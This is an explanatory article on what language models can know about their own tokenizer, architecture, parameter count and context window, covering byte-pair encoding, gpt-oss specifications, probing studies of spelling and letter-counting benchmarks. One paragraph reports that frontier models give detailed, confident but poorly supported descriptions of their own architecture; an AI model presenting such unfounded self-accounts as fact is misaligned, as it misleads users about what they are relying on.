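# What language models know about their own tokenization, architecture and size

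## How a language model is built and how it could learn facts about itself

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A program around it picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models like this that have had further training in conversation. Every model has a specification, which includes a scheme for cutting up text, a number of layers, a number of adjustable values and a limit on how much text it can handle at once.

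A language model's developers know its specification because they wrote it, but the model itself may not. Its training text includes descriptions of language models, though none of them necessarily describes that model. Users still ask it which model they are talking to, or whether a long contract will fit in its context window. The central question is which facts about its own specification a model can learn without being told, and answering it requires some knowledge of how language models are built.

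### From letters to numbered tokens

A neural network does arithmetic, so text has to reach it as numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, each typically a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary.

A vocabulary made only of whole words is never complete. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem in translation systems, whose vocabularies were typically limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words, too few to cover the new compounds that German speakers keep forming. The paper adapted byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994, to split words into smaller units. According to *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), byte-pair encoding is still the most widely used method, and developers tend to pick a tokenizer with little testing and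 rarely revisit the choice.

Byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary by counting. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a lesson from a company that hosts open models, uses a corpus with five distinct words: "hug" ten times, "pug" five, "pun" twelve, "bun" four and "hugs" five. The vocabulary starts as the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The algorithm finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, joins the pair into a new token, and counts again. At the outset the commonest pair is u followed by g, which turns up in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times. Four rounds go like this:

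| Pair joined | New token | Occurrences of the pair | Length of the corpus afterwards, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 113 |
| u + g | ug | 20 | 93 |
| u + n | un | 16 | 77 |
| h + ug | hug | 15 | 62 |
| p + un | pun | 12 | 50 |

The developer chooses the vocabulary size in advance, and merging stops when the vocabulary reaches that size. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits "bug", which never occurred in the corpus, into b + ug. It keeps "hug" whole because "hug" is the tenth entry in the vocabulary, and the network receives only the number 10, which carries no information about the letters h, u and g.

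Working tokenizers do the same on a much larger scale. The tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of letters, so it can represent any character, and has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 2025). GPT-4's tokenizer is called cl100k_base, according to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. It splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717, according to the blogger legoktm's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024). The network receives only these three numbers, not the letters, which is the usual explanation for language models' well-known failures to count the r's.

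### From numbers to a prediction

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two models that anyone can download, and the larger one makes a good worked example. Its tokenizer, o200k_harmony, has 201,088 tokens and numbers them differently, so the three numbers for "strawberry" do not apply here, but the steps are the same.

The network first looks up each token in a table. The table has one row per token, and each row is a list of 2,880 numbers called the token's embedding. When processing text, the network uses a token's number only to select its row. Training sets the contents of the rows, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

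The lists then pass through 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, where each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and a second part that works on each position separately. Both parts update the list. The list at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers, gives the example of the word "bank", which starts with the same embedding whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit. After the last layer, the hidden states in the two cases are very different. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of the list is its width.

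At the end the network compares the last hidden state, *h*, with an output list *u* for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σᵥ exp(*u*ᵥ · *h*)

The sum runs over all 201,088 tokens. When the model is in use, the surrounding program draws the next token from these probabilities, and the tokenizer converts that token's number back into text. During training, the document already contains the correct next token, and the training procedure shifts the network's values slightly to lower −log P(correct token). It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

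A parameter is any number that training sets in this way. The embedding table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, or 579 million parameters. The output lists have the same number, and the sum matches the 1.16 billion that OpenAI reports for the two together. Attention accounts for 0.96 billion. The other 114.71 billion are in the second part of the layers, which gpt-oss-120b divides into 128 "experts" per layer, with a small router that picks four of them for each token. The total is 116.8 billion, of which about 5.1 billion are used for any one token. The question "how many parameters do you have?" therefore has three defensible answers here: the 120 billion in the model's name, the full count of 116.8 billion, and the 5.1 billion used per token. OpenAI also stores the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each, which is an example of quantization (using fewer bits per parameter to save memory).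 The whole model then takes 60.8 GiB, whereas it would need about 218 GiB at 16 bits per parameter.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, has the same width and tokenizer but has 24 layers, 32 experts per layer and 20.9 billion parameters.

The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle at once. It was 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and is 131,072 for gpt-oss-120b. Unlike width or depth, the context window can change during training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family that was trained on stretches of 8,192 tokens for most of the run, before a separate stage with long documents lengthened the window. Such a model has spent most of its training under a limit that no longer applies.

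### One text, many lengths

A token count depends on the tokenizer. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another, and that one short sentence about a fox and a hedgehog takes from 15 to 18. They also compared ten tokenizers by compression ratio, the number of characters divided by the number of tokens. The highest and lowest ratios differed by roughly 20 to 50% on most kinds of text, and by 100% on emojis and long strings of digits.

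Tokenizers from a single company also differ, but less. Teaching slides from San Diego State University compare four OpenAI tokenizers on one text of 3,747 words. The two oldest both produce 5,145 tokens, cl100k_base produces 4,943, and the newer o200k_base produces 4,836.

This matters for self-knowledge because the web is full of rules of thumb about tokens. The most common is that a token equals about three quarters of a word. The rule works well on the SDSU text, but Roberts and colleagues measured 0.35 to 0.45 words per token on English words drawn at random from a dictionary. A model that learned the rule from its training data has learned a rough average over other models' tokenizers, which may be quite inaccurate for its own.

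### Three senses of knowing

"The model knows its tokenizer" can mean several things, and experiments that seem to contradict each other are often testing different ones.

A fact is encoded if researchers can read it from the model's internal numbers. They usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from an embedding or a hidden state. They train the probe on cases where they know the answer and test it on new ones. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because the probe itself was trained to extract it. A fact is usable if the model's behaviour depends on it in the right way, and reported if the model states it correctly when asked.

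In practice, a model can have usable knowledge of its tokenization without being able to report it correctly. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same text, but the tokenizer produces only one, the canonical tokenization. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models text split in other ways, which the models had never seen in training. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, kept 93.4% of its normal performance, and the models tested wrote their own answers in canonical tokens throughout. Yet the paper concludes that models treat oddly split text as misspelled, although every letter is in place. Versions without conversational training even continued the text with misspellings of their own, such as "haviin". A model that mistakes a different split for a spelling error is unlikely to report correctly what it has received.

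Models can also describe themselves with very little basis. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) documents that frontier models, when repeatedly asked to describe their own architecture, can give detailed, stable and technically plausible accounts that have much less support than their presentation suggests. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that an account is accurate, because a model may give the same wrong number every time.

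A less obvious problem is that a model can answer a question about itself correctly by saying what is true of language models in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), whose subtitle calls what models say about themselves "generic", controls for this by measuring how often each model answers yes to a family of questions and subtracting the average of other models. The raw rates correlate strongly between models, so a model could predict its own fairly well by describing a typical chatbot. The differences from the average barely correlate, so predicting them requires knowledge of the particular model. Questions about a model's context window or tokenizer need the same precaution. If most models of a given year have a window of 128,000 tokens, a model could give that figure correctly without knowing anything specific about itself.

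### Four routes to a fact

Facts about a network could enter its answers through the training signal, its internal states, observation of its own behaviour, or documentation, which is the only one of the four that requires someone to have written the fact down.

Training can teach a model a fact about itself if knowing that fact helps it predict the next token. Many facts about the tokenizer help, because the tokenizer determines what the next token is. A different tokenizer would turn the same web page into a different sequence, with different tokens to predict. Knowing its parameter count does not help a model in any obvious way. The two gpt-oss models, for example, share a tokenizer, so a web page gives both of them the same token sequence, and the larger model would not predict it any better if it knew its own size. *Strangers to Themselves* argues more generally that nothing in training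 selects for accurate self-models, but leaves open that extra training on a model's own measured behaviour could produce one.

Good evidence for this route would come from models that differ only in the fact in question. Such models exist for tokenizers. Meister cites fourteen, by Altintaş and colleagues, that have identical pretraining but different tokenizers. She also cites Lesci and colleagues, who showed that giving a string its own token, rather than splitting it into two, can raise the probability a model assigns to it by up to 17 times. The tokenizer clearly affects the network, but it would take further tests to show whether the network can use or describe that effect.

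Training can also teach a model facts that it can later state even though no document contained them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a result by Betley and colleagues, in which a model further trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". That statement describes the model's behavior, which is quite different from a fact about its architecture, such as its number of layers.

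Internal states are a suitable source for facts that change while the model runs, such as how far into a text it is or whether it recognises a name. Researchers can start by probing the hidden state for such a fact, then alter the state and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly. A harder test is whether the model has privileged access, meaning that it knows something about itself that an outside observer with the same visible evidence does not. Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test, also summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, and found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the others had trained on records of that behaviour. Even so, a model may answer questions about itself correctly without inspecting its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study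 in which the mechanism for "do I know this entity?" appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve what the model knows about the entity. A model can use such a separate signal to answer the question without retrieving that knowledge.

A model can observe its own behaviour because its output stays in the context window, where the model can read it like any other text. It can learn only what leaves visible traces there. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the program draws each token. A model writes a factual or a crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (a fictional creature), then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low. For comparison, models make the same judgment about a sentence that another model produced. If another model judges the sentence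 as well as the model that wrote it, the writer has used evidence available to any reader. The writer would still have learned a fact without being told, but not through private access.

Outsiders can use token counts to infer whether models share a tokenizer. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI had not confirmed that its GPT-6 models use the GPT-5 family's tokenizer, but that a programmer named William Liu sent the same 31 test inputs to seven models from both generations. The token counts were identical across all seven models for every input, totaling 44,794 per model, so the tokenizers are very probably the same. However, Liu got these counts from OpenAI's service, and a model has no access to them unless someone puts them in its prompt.

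A model can learn any fact about itself from documentation, including its name and parameter count, if someone publishes the fact and it reaches the model. The fact can appear in the training data or in the prompt, often in the system prompt, which is the text a developer or operator places before the conversation. To show that an answer came from a document, researchers can check whether the answer changes when they edit the document or disappears when they remove it.

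Timing limits what a model can learn about itself from pretraining. The gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and OpenAI published their model card in August 2025. GPT-5 came out in the same month with a cutoff of September 2024, as Barolo notes. The pretraining data for these models could not have included their own launch documents, though it could have included a great deal about their predecessors. Any correct output from such a model about its published specification has to come from later training, the prompt, or a good guess.

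Secrecy is the other obstacle. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, lists GPT-5.5 among the models it used. It gives the model's context window as 1,050,000 tokens and notes that the documentation it cites discloses neither the architecture nor the parameter count. An operator could copy the context window size into a system prompt, but only OpenAI could supply the parameter count.

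## How models learn the letters inside their tokens

A model that receives "signature" as a single number can usually spell it. The number doesn't encode the word's letters, so the model must have learned the spelling during training. Spelling is therefore a good test of whether a model can learn about its own tokens from text alone.

### One word, many splits

Training can teach spelling because a tokenizer does not cut a word the same way every time. GPT-style tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, and they treat capital and small letters as different characters. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, list some thirty splits of "signature" and its misspellings. In these examples, ␣ stands for a space:

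| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣signature | ␣signature |
| signature (no space before it) | sign + ature |
| Signature (no space before it) | Sign + ature |
| ␣SIGNATURE | ␣SIGN + ATURE |
| ␣signatre | ␣sign + atre |
| ␣signnature | ␣sign + nature |
| ␣signatyure | ␣sign + at + y + ure |

The network receives "sign", "Sign" and "␣sign" as three unrelated numbers, each with its own embedding. Inflection can also change how a word is split. The same tokenizer keeps "␣dictionary" whole but splits "␣dictionaries" into "␣diction" and "aries".

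Suppose a contract mentions "the signature below" and later has the heading "SIGNATURE", split into the tokens SIGN and ATURE. After SIGN, the model should give ATURE a high probability, and it will do so more reliably if it has learned that these two tokens spell the same word as the token "␣signature". The model would need to learn a great many such equivalences if it learned each one separately. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 466 common long words and found an average of 213 splits per word. Capitals and spaces accounted for fewer than 20 of these, and the rest probably came from misspellings and variants. They argue that learning the letters is a more general solution, because it also covers splits that the model has never seen.

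A model can learn the letters in a token most directly from text that spells the word out. In "s i g n a t u r e", each letter is a separate token, so a passage that puts this next to "signature" shows every letter in the word. Such passages are rare. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to reporting bias, meaning that people seldom write down which letters are in a word because any reader can see them.

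### What early probes found in the embeddings

The first measurements used models that are very small by current standards. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe called SpellingBee to spell a token from its embedding alone. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly for RoBERTa-Large, 32.9% for GPT2-Medium and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. When they replaced the embeddings with random vectors, it spelled none correctly.

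Part of that success came from related words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily guess "dogs". Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training set each test token's 20 nearest neighbours and any word with the same dictionary form. The scores fell to 17.7%, 16.5% and 19.5%. For the two English models, about a sixth of the vocabulary is a fairer estimate of what the probe can spell than the often-quoted third.

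Itzhak and Levy's probe may underestimate how much spelling information embeddings contain. They also tried it on CharacterBERT, a model that computes its word embeddings directly from letters. With related words removed from its training data, the probe spelled only 12.9% of CharacterBERT's words. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the letters are missing.

Itzhak and Levy also tested whether knowing how tokens are spelled helps a model predict text. They trained a set of embeddings to encode spelling, put them into an untrained RoBERTa-Large, and trained it in the usual way. For comparison, they trained a copy that started from random embeddings. After the first 1,000 training steps, the two models' losses on held-out text never differed by more than 0.01. They suggest that the ordinary model quickly learns all the spelling it needs. It may also need very little, in which case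 training would do little to make it learn more.

Kaushal and Mahowald asked an easier question, whether a token contains a given letter. They trained a separate classifier for each letter of the alphabet, on sets where half the tokens contained the letter, and didn't split words with the same dictionary form between training and test. They measured performance by F1 score, which reflects both missed letters and false alarms. Guessing scores about 50. They reported 93.7 for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 84.3 for GPT-2, and 67.6 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors.

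These headline figures are too high. Sato and Sasano (2026) point out in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* that the figures appear to match the results for the letter z only. Across the whole alphabet, they measured 88.0% accuracy for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2. They noticed that long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can gain accuracy just by detecting length. When they matched the lengths, accuracy fell to 84.0% and 75.5%. Both figures are still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the basic finding holds.

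Kaushal and Mahowald used their probe to test two simple explanations of how models learn the letters in their tokens. If the knowledge came from common words that people occasionally spell out, the probe should do best on common tokens, but it did slightly worse on them. If it came from alphabetical lists, the probe should detect first letters clearly better than later ones, but it detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters. Spelled-out words and word lists may still contribute, but they do not seem to be the main source.

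### Where the letters come from

Grammar is one source of information about letters. About 12% of words in American English contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can make a good guess about whether they contain a y. The four tokens that Kaushal and Mahowald's probe most confidently predicted to contain a y were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically". When they trained a probe on grammatical categories alone, it scored 61.2, against 49.7 for a random control, so grammar explains some of the result but far from all of it.

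They tested their main idea, the variety of splits, on simple word vectors. Their tokenizer normally cuts "schematics" into sche + mat + ics, but they made it choose a random alternative, such as schema + tics, for a set share of words. The probe scored 63.2 with no random splits, 66.0 when 5% of words were split randomly, and 62.3 when half were, perhaps because the model then saw too few examples of each token. The gain at 5% is small, and the experiment used a toy model and a small corpus, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how much large models rely on it.

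Sato and Sasano looked for the sources of models' letter knowledge by training small GPT-style models from scratch on altered text. When they trained a model on ordinary web text, a probe detected letters from its embeddings with 66.7% accuracy. They then replaced every letter with a random one at each occurrence, so that "she" became "xwe" in one place and "dmj" a few words later. The probe still reached 58.2%, although this text has no spelling rules to learn and they had expected accuracy to be at chance. When they used whole words as tokens instead of byte-pair encoding, accuracy dropped to exactly 50%.

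The remaining information must therefore come from the tokenizer. The order in which byte-pair encoding applies its merges affects which tokens end up next to each other. For example, the string "␣abcd" becomes ␣a + bcd if the tokenizer joins b and c before it considers c and d, but ␣ab + cd if c and d come first. Letter pairs that merge late are more often split between two tokens than pairs that merge early. A model that learns which tokens follow which, even from token numbers alone, therefore also learns something about the letters at their edges. Sato and Sasano confirmed this with a tokenizer whose merge rules they wrote themselves. The probe scored 62.4% with it, and 50.1% after they shuffled the tokens to destroy the pattern.

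English spelling is another clue to a token's letters. Sato and Sasano cut every word into blocks of three letters, so that "enterprise" became ent + erp + ris + e. The probe performed at chance (50.1%) on blocks at the start of a word, but reached 80.3% on later blocks, because the letters before them limit what can follow. Meaning and grammar mattered less in these small models. Removing grammatical endings from the training text lowered the probe's accuracy by three to four percentage points. Preventing the probe from exploiting groups such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", which share both letters and meaning, also lowered it by three to four points.

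Sato and Sasano could not rule out that their web text contained explicit word lists or spelling rules. It is also hard to see how clues that only make a token more likely to contain a certain letter could add up to a complete spelling. To write "s i g n a t u r e" without a mistake, a model needs the exact letters in the right order.

### How larger models spell a token

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Amber-6.7B. They used models with about 7 billion parameters because those with around 3 billion had spelled too poorly in preliminary trials. From each model's vocabulary, they took every token that starts a word and consists of at least five lowercase letters, including fragments such as "libert". The prompt gave three worked examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then the token to spell. An answer counted as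 correct only if every letter was right.

LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly and Amber only 58.86%. All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but was still above 70% for the fifth.

Hiraoka and Inui then looked for the letters in the embeddings by training a separate probe to predict the letter at each of the first five positions. They used 90% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. In LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, the probe predicted the first letter with more than 80% accuracy. Its accuracy fell at each later position, and the gap between its accuracy and that of the model's own spelling widened. With Amber's embeddings, the probe did poorly even on the first letter. The probes needed several layers, as a linear probe failed altogether.

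The researchers then ran the same probes on the hidden states. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they gave the model "token : t o" and took the hidden state at the last position in each layer. The probes did moderately well in the early layers, usually got worse in the middle, and then improved sharply at what the paper calls the breakthrough layer. In LLaMA3-8B this layer is a little under halfway through the network. In three of the four models (Amber is again the exception), attention to the original token is also strongest at the breakthrough layer, which suggests that the network retrieves the letters from the token there.

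High accuracy in the last layers is expected, because the hidden state there must produce the next letter. The comparison with the embeddings is also somewhat uneven, because a probe on the embedding of "token" has only that token as input, while the hidden state before the third letter already reflects "t" and "o". Some of the improvement could come from predicting letters from the earlier ones, since few English words begin "tok". Hiraoka and Inui found signs of this when they switched off the 100 most influential neurons for each position. This impaired LLaMA3 only a little for the first and second letters, but more for the third and later ones. They take this to mean that the network relies more on context as the word goes on.

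Kaushal and Mahowald concluded that models robustly encode characters, whereas one heading in Hiraoka and Inui's paper is "Embeddings do not Know Characters". Much of this conflict comes from differences in the probes' tasks. Kaushal and Mahowald's probe predicted whether a token contains a given letter, such as e, anywhere, and it could often do that from the kind of word. Hiraoka and Inui's probe had to identify the letter in a given position, such as third. Itzhak and Levy's probe had to output the letters in order, and it failed on most tokens. All three studies are consistent with embeddings that contain a lot of information about which letters are in a token and much less about their order.

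A probe can also fail when the model does have the letter information. The probe has to work on new tokens, so it can find this information only if different tokens encode it in a similar way. A network could instead store each token's spelling separately in its later layers and use the embedding to look it up. A probe on the embeddings would then miss the spellings, even though the model could spell well.

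Research on how words sound has found similar results. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, probed several models for rhymes and syllable counts. In Llama3.1-8B, a probe explained 18% of the variation in syllable count at the embedding layer and 71% a fifth of the way through the network. Part of this gap arises because they probed only the last token of each prompt, whose embedding carries no information about earlier tokens. They also inserted slashes between the letters so that the tokenizer had to separate them. This raised the rhyme probe's accuracy a fifth of the way through Llama3.1-8B from 79.8% to 85.1%. The model evidently had some knowledge of how letters relate to sounds but used it less well when it received whole tokens.

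### Why the ability can appear late and suddenly

Cosma and colleagues studied when during training a model learns to work with letters. They built an artificial language in which every word is a single token made of 4, 6 or 8 random letters, with vocabularies from 256 to 32,768 words. Each example was a sentence of 16 random words with an instruction. Of the 19 tasks, seven involved whole words, such as removing or swapping them, and twelve involved letters, such as removing every r, which would turn "Strawberries are red and sweet" into "Stawbeies ae ed and sweet". An altered word is no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into single letters. The model therefore has to learn how the whole-word tokens in the question relate to the single letters in the answer.

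Small models learned the word tasks easily. Their accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer words.

The paper describes the underlying problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If *X* is the text around a word and *C* is the word's sequence of letters, it is

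I(*X*; *C*) = E[ log ( p(*x*, *c*) / ( p(*x*) p(*c*) ) ) ]

Cosma and colleagues argue that context reveals almost nothing about a token's letters to a model that reads only tokens. Taken literally, this cannot be right. A word and its spelling determine each other, so context reveals as much about the spelling as about the word, and language models are good at predicting words from context. The argument is stronger if it means that very little text shows a token together with its letters.

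Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise using percolation theory, which studies how networks become connected. In their network, tokens form one row and letters another, and a line joins a token to a letter once the model learns that the token contains it. At first the lines form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of lines, the clusters quickly join into one large network. According to the theory, this is when the model starts to generalise to combinations it has not learned directly. For a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens with *k* letters each, the number of training steps needed to reach this point should grow in proportion to √(|*V*| · *k*). When they rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the starting points of the rise lined up.

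Their results for larger models allow a separate check. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, a model with 45 million parameters began to solve the letter tasks after 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million after 81,000. Doubling the vocabulary should multiply both figures by √2, or about 1.41. The actual figures were 260,000 and 110,000, increases by factors of 1.44 and 1.36. The smallest model, with 10 million parameters, had not begun to solve the tasks after 750,000 steps. When the researchers added a small module that gave it access to the letters inside each token, it began after 77,000 steps, so the lack of that access had caused the delay.

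Real training may be less abrupt, for two reasons. First, the artificial words are random strings, and the language has no grammar, spelling rules or partial splits, so it lacks nearly all the clues that Sato and Sasano identified. In their models, trained on ordinary text, letter knowledge was already present at the first checkpoint and then grew steadily, from 61.4% to 66.7% in the larger one. Second, Cosma and colleagues counted an answer only if it was entirely correct, and reversing a sentence of 16 four-letter words means getting 64 letters right. If the errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy per letter would get a whole sentence right about 0.1% of the time, and one with 99% about 53% of the time, so steady progress on letters would look like a sudden jump. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite earlier work in which softer measures turn upwards at the same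 points.

Cosma and colleagues also trained their smallest model on sentences from Wikipedia, using the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. It never learned the letter tasks, while the version with the extra module made clear progress. They conclude that larger vocabularies will make the problem worse. But among finished models, other differences can outweigh this effect. Of the four models Hiraoka and Inui tested, Amber was the worst at spelling, although its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens was by far the smallest.

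### Models spell better than they edit

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests whether a model that can spell out a word can also edit its letters. The benchmark's tasks are to spell words, join letters back into words, say whether a word contains a letter, and insert, delete, replace or swap letters. Most letter tasks have a matching version that uses the words of a sentence, to check whether the model understands the instruction. *StochasTok* (2025) gives examples of such edits with the word "there": adding b after every e makes "thebreb", deleting every e makes "thr", and swapping t and r makes "rhete".

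Edman and colleagues tested models from 7 to 132 billion parameters on common words, with four worked examples in each prompt. The models spelled very well but did much worse when they had to change letters. Command-R+, one of the largest, scored 72.8 percentage points lower at inserting letters than at inserting words. It scored 72% on deleting letters, among the better results. Larger models generally did better, but vocabulary size had no noticeable effect, contrary to what Cosma and colleagues' theory would suggest.

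Edman and colleagues then repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg". Tokenizers have no ready-made tokens for these strings, so they split them into pieces averaging 1.6 letters, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary words. The models did as well or better on the nonsense strings in every task except joining letters into a word, where they sometimes produced a real word instead, turning "c q n r w" into "conquer". The models therefore had trouble getting at letters inside long tokens, and the instructions were not the main obstacle.

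Newer models show the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CUTE's letter tasks for token-based models in three later papers, *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), *Byte Language Models* (2026) and *One Byte, One Token* (2026). A dash means no score is available here.

| Models | Spell | Delete | Insert | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 billion parameters (*From Bytes to Ideas*) | 91.5 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
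| Five models (*Byte Language Models*) | – | 24.1–41.1 | 17.3–31.5 | 3.2–18.0 |
| 27 billion parameters (*One Byte, One Token*) | – | 67.5 | 21.2 | 11.0 |

The model in the first row inserted whole words correctly only 15.9% of the time, so its low scores reflect trouble with the instructions as well as the letters. The five models in the second row are better evidence, because they inserted words with at least 97% accuracy. On random strings, they inserted letters with 79.4% to 95.1% accuracy. Comparable models that read single bytes instead of tokens scored above 99% on real words.

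Edman and colleagues suspect that spelling is so much easier because training data contains similar tasks. Hiraoka and Inui likewise describe spelling out as a learned task that does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) offers some support. It added information about letters and their positions to the embeddings of a model with 816 million parameters. The model became better at naming the letter at a given position, but both it and the unmodified version scored zero when asked to spell 100 words backwards. Both tended to write the word forwards, for example "wheat" instead of "taehw". So a model may have learned only one routine for using letters, even when they are available to it.

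Most of these scores come from models that answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning first can spell the word as separate letters and then edit them, which makes the task much more like the one with random strings. In *One Byte, One Token*, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy at inserting letters rose from 21.2% to about 85% when it reasoned before answering. The benefit depends on the task, and *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tested 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode, found that reasoning did not help uniformly. Reasoning also cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Even with reasoning, the 27-billion-parameter model scored only 34% when asked for the number of strokes in a Chinese character.

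## Why models miscount letters, and what the errors show

In 2024, "How many r's are in strawberry?" became the standard example online of an easy question that chatbots get wrong. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, recalls that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. This is odd, because even small models can spell most of their tokens.

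Counting letters correctly takes four steps. To count the r's in "strawberry", which GPT-4 receives as the tokens str, aw and berry, the model has to recover the spelling of each token, find the r's (one in str, none in aw, two in berry), add them up and state the total. An error at any step produces a wrong number, and the number alone is not enough to tell which step failed. People usually attribute the error to the first step, because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

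### The evidence against the tokenizer

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this explanation by changing how the same letters were split into tokens. They generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each of three length ranges, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one of the letters. They had no access to the tokenizer of a commercial model, so they varied the punctuation. The tokenizer merges a plain string such as "abba" into tokens of two to four letters. Putting spaces or commas between the letters separates them into different tokens, though often with a space or comma attached. Adding quotation marks makes every letter its own token.

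Each test had two versions. In one, the model had to answer immediately, and in the other, it wrote down a running count as it went through the string. The table gives the percentage of strings in which it counted the a's correctly.

| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, running count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
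| Plain (merged tokens) | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

When the model kept a running count, separating the letters raised accuracy on the same task from 45.7% to 96.8% for short strings and from 2.0% to 56.1% for long ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this by what they call token awareness. To keep a running count, a model needs information about how many a's each token contains. If it treats the token "abaa" as containing none, its count is three too low from then on. The errors on the long strings fit this explanation. GPT-4o mini's errors were all undercounts when the letters were merged into tokens. It sometimes counted too many a's once the letters were separated, but the largest errors disappeared.

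Even in this experiment, the tokenizer is only part of the problem. When the model had to answer immediately, separating the letters in the long strings raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and guessing would give 3 to 4%. When each letter is its own token, the model doesn't have to work out the spelling, so these remaining failures must come from matching the letters, adding up the matches or stating the total.

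The accuracy of the matching step seems to depend on the letter. In a test with strings of 80 to 100 letters, drawn at random from z, b, r and e, the model counted z correctly 61.6% of the time and e only 51.9%, even with every letter in its own token. The model did better on letters that are rarer in English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information. The token "a", for instance, is also a word.

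Random strings are a particularly hard case because people rarely write about the letters in "abaa", whereas a model gets many clues to the spelling of "berry" during training. With real words, *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) found that feeding the word to models as single-letter tokens gave similar or worse results. This should have helped if models miscounted only because tokens hide the letters.

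### Which words go wrong

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, object that inserted punctuation makes the input longer and unlike the text a model was trained on. They left the words unchanged and looked at which ones models get wrong. Their benchmark draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and asks four kinds of question. They tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, and told them to reply with only a number, so no model could spell the word out first.

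| Task | Example | GPT-4o (%) | Average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 65.5 | 48.0 |
| Find the first occurrence | e in "cheese": 2 | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| Find the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.1 | 32.4 |

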